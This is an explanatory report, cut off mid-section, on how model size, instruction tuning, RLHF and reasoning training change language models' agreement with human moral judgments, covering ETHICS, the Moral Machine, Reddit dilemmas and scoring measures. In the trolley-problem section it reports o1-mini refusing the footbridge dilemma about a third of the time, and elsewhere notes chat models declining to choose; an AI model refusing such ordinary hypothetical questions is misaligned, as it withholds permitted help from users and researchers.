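# How Model Scale, Instruction Tuning and RLHF Change Agreement with Human Moral Judgments

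## How models are trained and how moral agreement is scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers first train it for a long stage on an enormous body of text, then for shorter stages on example instructions, answers that raters liked, and problems with checkable solutions. People ask these programs moral questions, such as whether to confront a friend or whether they owe a brother his school fees, and researchers compare the programs' verdicts with those people give on the same cases.

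How closely a model agrees with human moral judgments depends on which training stages it has gone through, and at least as much on how the researcher measures agreement. A model can side with the majority on almost every case and still badly misrepresent how opinion is split. A claim like "training made the model agree more with humans" therefore means little unless the measure is specified.

### From base model to chat model

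Developers first train a base model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers (parameters), to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast collection of text. The base model is good at continuing text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

All later training is called post-training, and it usually begins with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example requests with good answers and train the base model to produce similar answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, describes the gain as answers "in the right shape", meaning that the model now replies to a request instead of just continuing the text.

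Preference tuning makes a model more likely to give answers that raters prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it in three steps: people mark which answers they prefer, a separate reward model learns to predict those preferences, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a related method that takes less compute, learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

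Reasoning training, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards a model for reaching answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem or code that passes its tests. Models trained this way write long working before they answer. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the language model's developers chose RLVR over RLHF because every training prompt had an automatic correctness check, so they could avoid using a reward model and the noise it would add. Moral questions, such as whether it was wrong to skip a sister's wedding, have no automatic check, so any effect of RLVR on moral verdicts is most likely a side effect.

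Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how today's post-training methods developed around RLHF. *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022) examines an early and influential case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI started with its base model GPT-3, had contractors write sample answers for instruction tuning and rate competing answers for the reward model, and then ran the reinforcement learning. The human feedback therefore reflected the preferences of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI, trained for the job, and gave detailed written instructions. In newer recipes, some of the feedback comes from models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the preference data for one line of the open model Olmo 3 include pairs judged by a GPT model.

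Olmo 3 comes up often in this research because its developers publish the training data and the intermediate versions (checkpoints). Its training, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), follows the standard order: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning. The version with 7 billion parameters was trained on about 6 trillion tokens in its main pretraining run. Its conversational line was then trained on about 2.2 million instruction examples, some 260,000 preference pairs, and roughly 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts. By contrast, Apertus 1.5, another open model, goes through reinforcement learning before DPO. Mellum 2 goes straight from instruction tuning to RLVR, and according to *What Broke & Why*, developers of reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning. Two chat models (models that have been through post-training and answer in dialogue)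 may therefore have little in common beyond the label "post-trained".

The clean way to learn how post-training changed a model's verdicts is to test the base model and the chat model made from it on the same items. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this, and for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 it also follows the change stage by stage. It includes a version of Olmo 3 made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Researchers can also rerun a training stage, as a team did with Olmo 3 for *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data.

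Many studies of moral judgment test only finished chat models. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations and favoured chat models, reasoning that base models often give unreliable responses to conversational prompts. This suits a study of model size, which found that larger models' judgments were closer to people's, but it cannot show what any single training stage contributed. Even open checkpoints do not always isolate a single stage. The conversational line of Olmo 3 begins its instruction tuning from a checkpoint already trained on reasoning examples, so comparing the base model with the conversational SFT model measures the combined effect of both kinds of training.

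### What the tests ask

The standard test against a majority label is ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 items that *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced. It has five parts, four of them built on ideas from moral philosophy:

- Justice asks whether a person's reason for treating someone differently, or for claiming to deserve something, is reasonable.
- Deontology, the ethics of duties, asks whether an excuse for leaving a duty undone holds up, or whether a duty follows from someone's role.
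- Virtue ethics asks whether a character in a short scene shows a given trait.
- Utilitarianism asks which of two similar situations brings more well-being.
- Commonsense morality asks whether the narrator did something clearly wrong. Some of the scenes are a sentence or two long and others are full Reddit posts.

Crowd workers wrote most of the scenes in ETHICS, other crowd workers labelled them again, and the researchers discarded items on which the labellers disagreed. They kept a Reddit post only if at least 95% of the voters had given the same verdict. ETHICS therefore tests clear cases by design, and a high score shows that a model can identify moral judgments that nearly everyone shares. In justice, deontology and virtue ethics, related items are grouped, and a model gets credit for a group only if it answers every item correctly. With a group of four yes-or-no items, random guessing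 gets all four right one time in sixteen, so scores from these parts are not directly comparable with the plain percentages from the others.

*JETHICS* (2025) has the same five parts as ETHICS but uses Japanese raters, and it includes nearly 20,000 commonsense items. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each part, and collected new judgments of each item from three people.

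Other tests preserve the disagreement among human judgments. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, propose that a model should be as likely to give any response to a prompt as a reference population is, so a test must specify that population. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, built such a test from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and commenters judge who was in the wrong. They collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and had a language model retell each one in neutral terms, since models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text and might reproduce a memorised verdict. They kept only the 7.2% that the same model never identified as coming from the forum, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 individual judgments of "acceptable" or "unacceptable", an average of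 32 per dilemma.

The Moral Machine measures something else again: which features of a case move the verdict, and by how much. It began as a website on which visitors decided what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do, stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *The Moral Machine Experiment*, gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas vary nine factors:

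- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or unfit
- high or low social status
- lawful or unlawful crossing
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

Because the site shuffled these factors more or less independently, the researchers could work out the pull of each one with the others averaged away. The result for a factor $k$ is its average marginal component effect, or AMCE:

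$$\text{AMCE}_k = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{one side of } k) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{the other side of } k)$$

For age, the probability that visitors spared young characters was 0.49 higher than the probability that they spared old ones. Since one group always lives and the other dies, visitors spared the young in roughly 75% of decisions and the old in roughly 25%.

A model can take the same test in words. Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, turned the pictures into text, generated up to 50,000 dilemmas per model, and asked each time for "Case 1" or "Case 2". The nine AMCEs form a list of nine numbers for the model, $a$, and another for people, $h$. The score is the straight-line distance between them:

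$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (a_k - h_k)^2}$$

A $D$ of zero would be a perfect match. A model that always spares the young has an AMCE of 1.00 for age, which is in the same direction as the human majority's preference but still 0.51 from the human value. $D$ therefore increases when a model is too one-sided as well as when it leans the wrong way. However, a model could give one fixed answer to each dilemma and still spare the young in three quarters of dilemmas overall, so matching factor weights do not prove that a model reproduces human disagreement on any particular case. Takemoto also excluded replies that chose neither case, which removed about 20% of replies from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The 13-billion-parameter version almost never chose and was left out of the results. If post-training teaches a model to decline such questions, a score that ignores refusals will not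 measure that effect.

### Four scores and one divided crowd

Let $p$ be the share of people who call an act acceptable and $q$ the share of the time a model does. Majority agreement is the proportion of the $N$ test items on which the model's verdict $m_i$ equals the verdict $h_i$ that most people gave:

$$\text{majority agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[m_i = h_i]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. Machidon and colleagues use this measure but exclude items on which people had no majority judgment.

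The absolute difference in proportions is simply

$$\Delta = |p - q|$$

averaged over items. It is the score that Russo and colleagues report, and lower is better. For questions with more than two options, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, use total variation: add up the gaps over all the options and halve the sum, which on a yes-or-no question gives $\Delta$ again. Confusingly, their name for this distance is "distributional alignment", so in their tables a smaller alignment is a better one.

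Log loss looks at the probability the model gave to the answer each person actually chose. Averaged over people, on a yes-or-no question, it is

$$L = -\big[\,p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)\,\big]$$

where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Lower is better here too, and confident mistakes are very expensive. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, apply it, under the name negative log-likelihood, to nearly 26 million responses from psychology experiments.

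Entropy measures only how spread out a set of answers is:

$$H = -\big[\,q \ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)\,\big]$$

It is zero when every answer is the same and peaks at $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for an even split.

Suppose six in ten people call an act acceptable. Model A calls it acceptable 99% of the time, model B 55% and model C 45%.

| | Share "acceptable" | Matches the majority? | Absolute difference | Log loss | Entropy |
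|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | – | – | – | 0.67 |
| Model A | 99% | yes | 0.39 | 1.85 | 0.06 |
| Model B | 55% | yes | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Model C | 45% | no | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Models A and B pass on majority agreement, and C fails. C matches the human split much better than A does, because A gives a probability of only 0.01 to the answer chosen by the four people who objected. A's log loss is $-\ln 0.01$, or about 4.6, for each of those four people and close to zero for each of the six who agreed. If post-training turned model C into model A, researchers could truthfully report either that agreement with humans had improved or that it had got much worse, depending on which measure they used.

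Even a perfect model cannot reach a log loss of zero when people disagree. Here, a model that gave exactly 60% would have a loss of 0.67, which is the entropy of the human answers, and a coin flip would have a loss of 0.69. So B is almost as good as possible, and C is slightly worse than a coin flip. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports $(\ln k - L)/\ln k$, where $L$ is the log loss and $k$ is the number of options, so that a score of zero means chance. On a case as divided as this one, the perfect model would score only about 0.03. A low score on contested questions may therefore reflect disagreement among people more than a failure of the model.

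Entropy alone cannot distinguish B from C. A model that called the act acceptable 40% of the time would also have the same entropy as the human answers, but with the opposite majority. Variance has the same limitation, since it is identical for shares of 0.2 and 0.8. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) still use it in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* to check whether a model's answers vary most on the items where people's answers vary most, because a model that can flag contested cases is useful even when its percentages are inaccurate.

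### Getting a verdict out of a model

All of this assumes that $q$ is already available. Researchers get it in one of three ways, and the choice of method can change the score more than the choice of model does.

The most direct method uses token probabilities. Before a model prints "A" or "B", it computes a probability for each, and the researcher records those. A second method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Russo and colleagues did this, asking once for every human judgment they had. Meister and colleagues tried a variant in which the model writes a sequence of 30 answers in a single response. A third method is to ask the model what percentage of people would call an action acceptable.

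Meister and colleagues show how much these readouts can differ with a test that involves no opinions. They told a model the bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities were far from that bias, while the written sequence and the stated percentage were much closer. The same happened with real survey questions, where the models had to answer as a given demographic group. GPT-4's average distance from the group was 0.550 by token probabilities, 0.278 by written sequence and 0.229 by stated percentages. Spreading the answers evenly over all options gave 0.363, so GPT-4 did worse than this baseline by token probabilities and better by the other two readouts. Much of the error in the token probabilities came from overconfidence, since flattening them with a standard correction reduced GPT-4's distance to 0.273. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human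 Opinion* (2025) also describes token probabilities as usually much more concentrated than real opinion, and relies on stated percentages for that reason.

A baseline in the same study confirms the three-model example on real data. It put all the weight on each group's most popular answer, so it agreed perfectly with the majority, yet its distance was 0.712, about twice that of the even spread.

Stated percentages test whether a model can report what people think, while token probabilities and samples test how the model itself answers, which is closer to what a user with a dilemma will see. Ni and colleagues compared stated percentages with repeated sampling in 120 settings, covering hate speech, emotion labels and preferences between chatbot answers. Stated percentages came closer to the human split in 92.5% of the comparisons, but did better in only 28.3% when the task was to name the majority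 label.

Sampling also introduces error. Ni and colleagues drew ten answers per item, which leaves a typical error of about 0.16 on an evenly divided question, as large as model C's distance from the crowd. If the researcher draws one answer per item and scores it against the majority, model B passes 55% of the time and model A passes 99%, so A scores higher because it is overconfident. Many base models do not reliably give a percentage or even a plain verdict when asked. But a study that measures base models one way and chat models another changes both the type of model and the method of measurement.

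### Who the humans are

The human judgments used for scoring come mostly from people who were easy to reach. The ETHICS labels come from English-speaking crowd workers in the United States, Britain and Canada. Raters in India agreed with these labels 93.9% of the time, but the researchers had already removed items on which people were likely to differ. The verdicts in Russo and colleagues' dataset come from Reddit users who chose to comment on a stranger's quarrel, and only some give their age or gender.

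The Moral Machine has by far the most participants, but they are not a representative sample. They chose to take part, and among the 492,921 who filled in the optional survey, most were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American respondents to match the US population and found that the effects kept their direction and order, apart from the weak preference between pedestrians and passengers. They still warn policymakers against treating the data as definitive. The single human vector that models are compared with also averages over regional differences. For example, the preference for sparing the young is much weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries than in a cluster centred on Latin America.

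The question format may also have produced some of the preferences. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that people appear to want lives treated unequally because they are forced to choose between two groups, and that with a revised format they want cars to treat human lives equally. If this is right, a model that matches the human weights for gender or social status reproduces an artefact of the questionnaire.

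Even a perfect sample would show only what people think, not whether they are right. Machidon and colleagues call their majority label a pragmatic comparison point, not moral ground truth, and add that a model can reach the same verdict as people for quite different reasons. Sorensen and colleagues point out that a model that mirrors a population will also repeat its harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are. Matching human preferences can also conflict with an ethical rule. Sparing the young is one of the three strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data, but a German ethics commission's 2017 rules for automated driving prohibit any distinction by age. A model that followed the German rule would be at least 0.49 away from the human vector, however it treated the other eight factors.

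## What model size and successive generations change

Larger language models tend to weigh the features of a Moral Machine dilemma more as people do. But agreement improves slowly with size, and a newer version of a model often agrees with people less than the version it replaced. Large models are also more one-sided on dilemmas that divide people, and on international surveys of moral attitudes some of the largest do worse than models a small fraction of their size.

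### How distance falls with size

The broadest evidence is Takemoto's comparison of 75 configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. A configuration is a model in a particular version and mode, so DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 count separately, and so does one model with its extended reasoning switched on or off. Most configurations judged 10,000 dilemmas. Those that reasoned at length judged the first 5,000, because they take longer to answer. The distance $D$ between a model's nine factor weights and the human ones fell with size $S$ roughly as a power law:

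$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

The exponent has a standard error of 0.01. The distance is about 21% smaller for a model ten times as large ($10^{-0.10} \approx 0.79$) and about 37% smaller for one a hundred times as large ($100^{-0.10} \approx 0.63$). Halving the distance takes a model roughly 1,000 times as large, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

Size accounts for half of the variation in distance across models ($R^2 = 0.50$, with both on logarithmic scales). A logarithmic curve fits almost as well ($R^2 = 0.47$), so the data support a slow decline more strongly than they support a power law specifically. A typical model's distance is between a fifth and a quarter above or below the fitted line, and a tenfold change in size shifts the line by about the same amount. Large models cluster more tightly around the line than small ones, although Takemoto judged this from the plot and did not test it.

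A model that flipped a coin on every dilemma would have nine weights of zero, so its distance from the human vector would equal that vector's length, about 1.1. Takemoto's fitted line falls to 1.1 only at around 10 billion parameters, so the average model below that size is farther from people than a coin would be. This can happen only if the model weights some factors in the opposite direction from people or weights others much too heavily. Some of the improvement among small models may come from models starting to follow the dilemma at all.

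Takemoto also ran mixed-effects regressions, which let each family of models have its own baseline and its own slope. The effect of size survived. Adding the release date did not improve the fit ($p = 0.76$), but adding whether a model reasons at length before answering did ($p = 0.007$), and this benefit was larger in small models ($p = 0.025$). The published coefficients imply the following:

| Parameters | Fitted distance, from size alone | Change in distance with extended reasoning |
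|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.39 | −30% |
| 10 billion | 1.11 | −20% |
| 100 billion | 0.89 | −9% |
| 1,000 billion | 0.71 | +4% |

The benefit of extended reasoning disappears at around 550 billion parameters, and the small reversal in the last row is well within the error. For a 10-billion-parameter model, extended reasoning helps about as much as a tenfold increase in size. Some of the comparisons are between two modes of the same model, so the benefit may come as much from writing out the reasoning as from training the model to reason.

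### Size or the training that comes with it

Takemoto's data support the claim that, among the models people can currently use, the larger ones make moral judgments closer to those of the average Moral Machine visitor, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that human-like moral judgment emerges with computational scale.

The main difficulty is post-training. The sample consists mostly of chat models, so nearly all of them had gone through instruction tuning, and usually preference tuning as well. Developers may put more effort into these stages for their flagship models. The regressions don't account for that effort, so the slope for size may include part of the effect of post-training. Family baselines help only a little, because a developer can post-train the small and large models in a family differently. Takemoto acknowledges that size is correlated with computing budget, architecture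 and training method, and that separating their effects would take controlled experiments that are impractical at this scale.

The size figures are also uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish parameter counts, so the analysis uses estimates from the literature for the GPT and Claude models. The regressions divide all 75 configurations into five groups, one of which is "Other". The estimated correlation between the groups' baselines and slopes was −1.00, which is usually a sign that there are too few groups to estimate both.

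The null result for release date is weak evidence that newer training methods make no difference, because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. Takemoto also warns that the slope might differ if the models were compared with the preferences of a particular region, since visitors from Western countries dominate the human average.

### What an update does

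*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024), which predates the scaling study, tested 52 models on the same kind of dilemmas and followed several of them from version to version. If size were the main influence, a new version of a model at the same size should stay at about the same distance from human judgments. Among the open models, whose parameter counts are public, larger models again tended to be closer to human judgments, with a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance. Open models above 10 billion parameters had a median distance of 0.9, the same as the proprietary models, compared with 1.2 for all open models.

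Updates followed no such pattern:

| Model line | Versions, older to newer | Distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion | 1, 1.1, 2 | 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 |
| Llama, 7–8 billion | 2, 3, 3.1 | 1.1, 0.8, 1.6 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 3, 3.1, 3.3 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 3, 3.5, 3.5 (October 2024) | 1.2, 0.9, 1.0 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | several releases of each | 0.6–0.8, then 0.9–1.0 |

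The 8-billion-parameter model's distance from human judgments doubled from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Under the later scaling law, distance doubles when a model is a thousand times smaller, so something other than parameter count must have caused the change. The obvious candidates are the training data and the post-training, but the study's results don't show which was responsible. The distance barely changed for the 70-billion-parameter Llamas over the same period, so large models may be more stable under retraining. However, this evidence comes from only three versions of one model, and the GPT-4 line did move further from human judgments when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-4o.

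A single distance can also hide large changes in individual factors. Between versions 001 and 002, Gemini 1.5 Flash went from favouring passengers over pedestrians with a weight of 0.7 to favouring pedestrians with the same weight. The share of dilemmas in which it spared the pedestrians rose from about 15% to about 85%, compared with about 55% for people. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 strongly favoured people who were crossing lawfully, with a weight of 0.7, but the versions from June onwards hardly distinguished them from people crossing unlawfully.

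Many of the models that favour the same side as people favour it far too strongly. GPT-4's weights for sparing humans over pets and for sparing more lives both exceeded 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. This means that people save the larger group in roughly 80% of dilemmas, while GPT-4 does so in more than 95%. On these dilemmas, GPT-4 would score almost perfectly on a test of majority agreement. GPT-4o came closer to people on the number of lives but overweighted lawful crossing instead, at 0.8, twice the human value. It also gave age a weight of only 0.2, compared with 0.5 for people.

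### Counting lives

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) tests whether newer models are more utilitarian, that is, more willing to harm one person to save several. The researchers asked GPT-4o and o1-mini about two classic dilemmas, putting each question to each model 1,000 times. OpenAI released o1-mini a month after the version of GPT-4o they tested and trained it to reason before answering. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

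| | GPT-4o: yes | GPT-4o: no | o1-mini: yes | o1-mini: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever | 41.5% | 30.7% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Push the man | 0.0% | 89.0% | 40.1% | 19.4% |

The remaining answers were evasions or refusals. o1-mini refused the footbridge question a third of the time, probably because of content filters, and said yes in 60% of the cases where it did respond. The change is very large, but it is hard to attribute to the new generation itself because the two models differ in reasoning training and probably in size, and the study used only one wording per dilemma. That wording also named the dilemma and told the model that it was familiar with it, so the answers may partly reflect what each model had read about two famous puzzles.

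Pfeffer and colleagues liken GPT-4o's divided answers on the trolley problem to those in existing surveys of people; they did not run a survey themselves. If they are right, GPT-4o was more human-like on this question than the newer o1-mini. In the Moral Machine results, however, o1-mini was closer to people, with a distance of 0.7 compared with 0.9 to 1.0 for GPT-4o. Although o1-mini saved the larger group practically every time, closer matches on other preferences offset this. For instance, it was almost neutral between passengers and pedestrians, as people are. Which model agrees better with people depends on whether the researcher looks at the spread of answers to one dilemma or at nine weights averaged over thousands of dilemmas.

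In a much larger set of models, the move towards counting lives depends on the case. For *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) wrote 640 short dilemmas about self-driving cars and had models explain their reasoning before choosing. Another model then sorted the reasons into 16 types, half about outcomes, such as saving the most lives, and half about duties and principles, such as treating everyone as equal or protecting the vulnerable. The resulting score runs from −1, when every reason is about duty, to +1, when every reason is about outcomes.

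Samway and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Across all the dilemmas, capability had no significant relation to the type of reasoning ($r = -0.23$), but the trend differed depending on whether the groups were the same size. When the groups were equal in number, such as one girl against one elderly woman, more capable models gave more reasons based on duty ($r = -0.63$). When the numbers differed, such as one girl against five elderly women, more capable models gave more reasons based on outcomes ($r = 0.43$). More capable models thus seem to fall back on duty when the number of lives doesn't favor either side.

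It is doubtful that this brings the models closer to human judgments, and the study did not measure whether it does. When two groups are the same size, the most natural principle is that all lives count equally, but Moral Machine visitors strongly favour the young. A model that becomes less likely to rank a girl above an elderly woman therefore agrees less with those visitors, whether or not the change is ethically right.

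The same study provides some of the best evidence that training can change moral reasoning while size stays fixed. Samway and colleagues compared Tülu 2, an instruction-tuned model with 13 billion parameters, with 12 versions that its developers had tuned further by DPO, each on a different preference dataset. The reasoning score changed by −0.05 to +0.24, depending on the dataset. The share of unequal dilemmas in which the model saved the larger group changed less, by −2 to +9 percentage points.

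Training to reason had a bigger effect than model size on how often Llama 3.1 saved the larger group in unequal dilemmas. It did so in 58% of them at 8 billion parameters and 74% at 70 billion, but a version of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did so in 87%. Asking for reasons first instead of the decision also raised the share, from 64% to 79% on average across the ordinary models.

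### Firmer answers where people are divided

Moral Machine weights are a poor guide to how large models handle a single contested case. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 chat models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save some hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that holds them. Each model answered every dilemma 60 times, across several wordings and both orders of the options, with extended reasoning turned off.

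For most developers, newer models kept to the rule more often than older ones did. Larger models were more decisive. Models under 10 billion parameters gave a near-even split of answers, between 40% and 60%, on 17% of the dilemmas, while models over 100 billion did so on only 6.5%. On average, the two groups chose to break the rule almost equally often, so size did not push the verdicts in one direction.

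People were much less sure. Sauter and Schirmer gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 volunteers, who chose the rule-breaking action 57% of the time on average. On 12 of the 20, the majority was 70% or smaller. A model that always gives the same answer to such a dilemma matches that split poorly, and the newer models' preference for rules often puts them in the minority too. When the researchers sorted each dilemma into "keeps the rule", "breaks the rule" or "ambiguous", the OpenAI model that best matched the volunteers was GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, which agreed with them on 13 of the 20. GPT-5.1 did no better. With only 20 dilemmas, each one changes a model's score by five percentage points, so the exact ranking means little. The volunteers were also mostly young Europeans, and the researchers had told them to go with their gut feeling.

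In another respect the large models looked more human. Sauter and Schirmer rewrote the dilemmas to add details that are known to sway people, and measured how much more often the rule-breaking action was chosen:

| Detail added to the dilemma | Models under 10 billion | Models over 100 billion | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit of breaking the rule, spelled out | +11 points | +12 points | +8 points |
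| A vivid description of the suffering | +5 points | +9 points | +11 points |
| A family member in place of a stranger | +3 points | +11 points | +12 points |

Small models respond mainly to an explicit argument about benefits. Large models also respond to suffering and family ties, about as much as people do. These averages could easily change, because the group of large models appears to be very small, given that its members all score the same on decisiveness. Even when the averages match, models and people can change their minds about different cases. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlation with people across individual dilemmas was 0.09 when the added detail was a family tie.

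Larger models also give reasons for their moral judgments that are slightly less like those of most adults. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six well-known dilemmas to 13 models and had other models grade the explanations on Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Stage 4, reasoning from law and social order, is the most common among adults, at about 50%, while stages 5 and 6, which appeal to abstract principles, make up about 20%. In the models' answers, stages 5 and 6 accounted for 86% and stage 4 for 10%. Larger models scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.52), but the effect was small and levelled off beyond about 70 billion parameters. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, had an average stage of 5.17.

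Kasat and colleagues suspect that alignment training teaches models to sound principled. That fits the narrow range of the scores, but they tested only finished models, so they could not compare explanations from before and after such training. The human percentages are also rough norms from the psychological literature and do not come from people answering the same prompts.

### Where larger models did no better

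Surveys of moral attitudes provide the clearest evidence against a general benefit of size. The World Values Survey asked people in 55 countries how justifiable they find 19 things, such as divorce, euthanasia and cheating on taxes. A Pew Research Center survey covered eight similar topics in 39 countries. A model that captured these attitudes would predict both each country's average view and which topics countries disagree on.

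*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found no convincing effect of model size, and found that none of the models tested understood morality across cultures. It compared the probabilities that each model gave to pairs of statements, such as "In Egypt divorce is always justifiable" and the same sentence with "never" in place of "always". The models rated most behaviour as far more acceptable than people did and greatly understated the differences between countries. None could reliably tell which topics were contested.

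This is a weak test of scale, however. The models spanned only a sixfold range, from 125 million to 774 million parameters, and all but the largest few were smaller than the smallest chat models usually sold today. If the Moral Machine slope held here, a sixfold increase in size would cut the distance by about 17%, which could easily go undetected in a comparison of five models.

The same group then tested much larger models. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) scores each model by the correlation between its ratings and the national averages, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

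| Model | Parameters | World Values Survey | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 0.117 billion | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3, instruction-tuned | 70 billion | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | −0.33 | −0.60 |
| Qwen | 72 billion | −0.08 | −0.06 |

The smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019, beat all three models of around 70 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored well, at 0.50 and 0.62, but its interface did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers asked it for a numerical rating instead. Its lead may owe as much to this different method as to its size or training. Using token probabilities may have lowered Llama 3.3's score, since the probability that a chat model assigns to a bare sentence can be a poor guide to how it would answer a question. Both studies also coded "don't know" and missing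 answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which distorts the human averages by making a country look stricter the more of its people declined to answer.

Two of these models also appear in the Moral Machine study, where their order is reversed. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was among the open models closest to human judgments, at a distance of 0.8, and Gemma 2, with 9 billion, was among the farthest, at about 2.0. On the surveys, Gemma tracks national opinion fairly well and Llama does not track it at all. The readout may explain part of the reversal, but the tasks also differ. In the Moral Machine task the model chooses whom to save, while the surveys test whether it knows what people in Egypt or Brazil think about divorce. A larger model could improve at one task without improving at the other.

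## Base models compared with the chat models made from them

Comparing a base model with the chat model made from it keeps size and pretraining fixed. In the largest study of such pairs, chat models were slightly worse than their base models at predicting how people respond in psychology experiments. A smaller study of moral dilemmas found that one chat model strongly preferred inaction and the answer "no", while its base model did not strongly prefer either. However, a base model and a chat model rarely handle the same prompt equally well, so the prompts may account for some of the difference.

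### Predicting what people do in experiments

Binz and colleagues ran their comparison on Psych-201, a dataset that researchers contributed in response to a public call. It contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. Each entry is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, the questions and every response. In one experiment, people press one key if a string of letters such as "bloodshed" is an English word and another key if it is not.

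The researchers give the model the transcript and record the probability it assigns to each of the participant's responses. The score is the average log loss. The transcript includes the participant's earlier responses, so a model can use them to predict later ones and could score well even if its own choices were quite different from the participant's. In a Moral Machine session, for instance, if a visitor kept saving the pets, the model could predict that the visitor would do so again.

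For each experiment, Binz and colleagues calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two models' losses divided by the typical spread of those losses, and averaged it over experiments. A positive value means that post-training made the predictions worse. The average was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for vision models, which also accept images. The instruction-tuned group includes finished chat models such as Llama 3.2 Instruct, so the 0.11 does not measure the effect of supervised fine-tuning alone. The base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison in all three families tested (Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3).

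These effects are consistent but small. Psychologists conventionally call a $d$ of 0.2 small, and 0.11 is about half that. If the losses follow a bell curve, a randomly drawn loss from the base model would be lower than one from the chat model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The gap has grown with each generation of Qwen models:

| Generation | Average $d$, chat model against base model |
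|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.16 |

The gap widened at least partly because the base models improved over the same period. The chat models may have improved too, but more slowly, so a wider gap does not necessarily mean that the newest chat models predict people worse than older ones did. The trend comes from a single developer's models, and Binz and colleagues think changes in post-training caused it.

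### Why sharper answers are not the whole explanation

An obvious explanation is that chat models are overconfident. Post-training often makes a model's answers more uniform, which can raise log loss even if its most probable answer stays the same.

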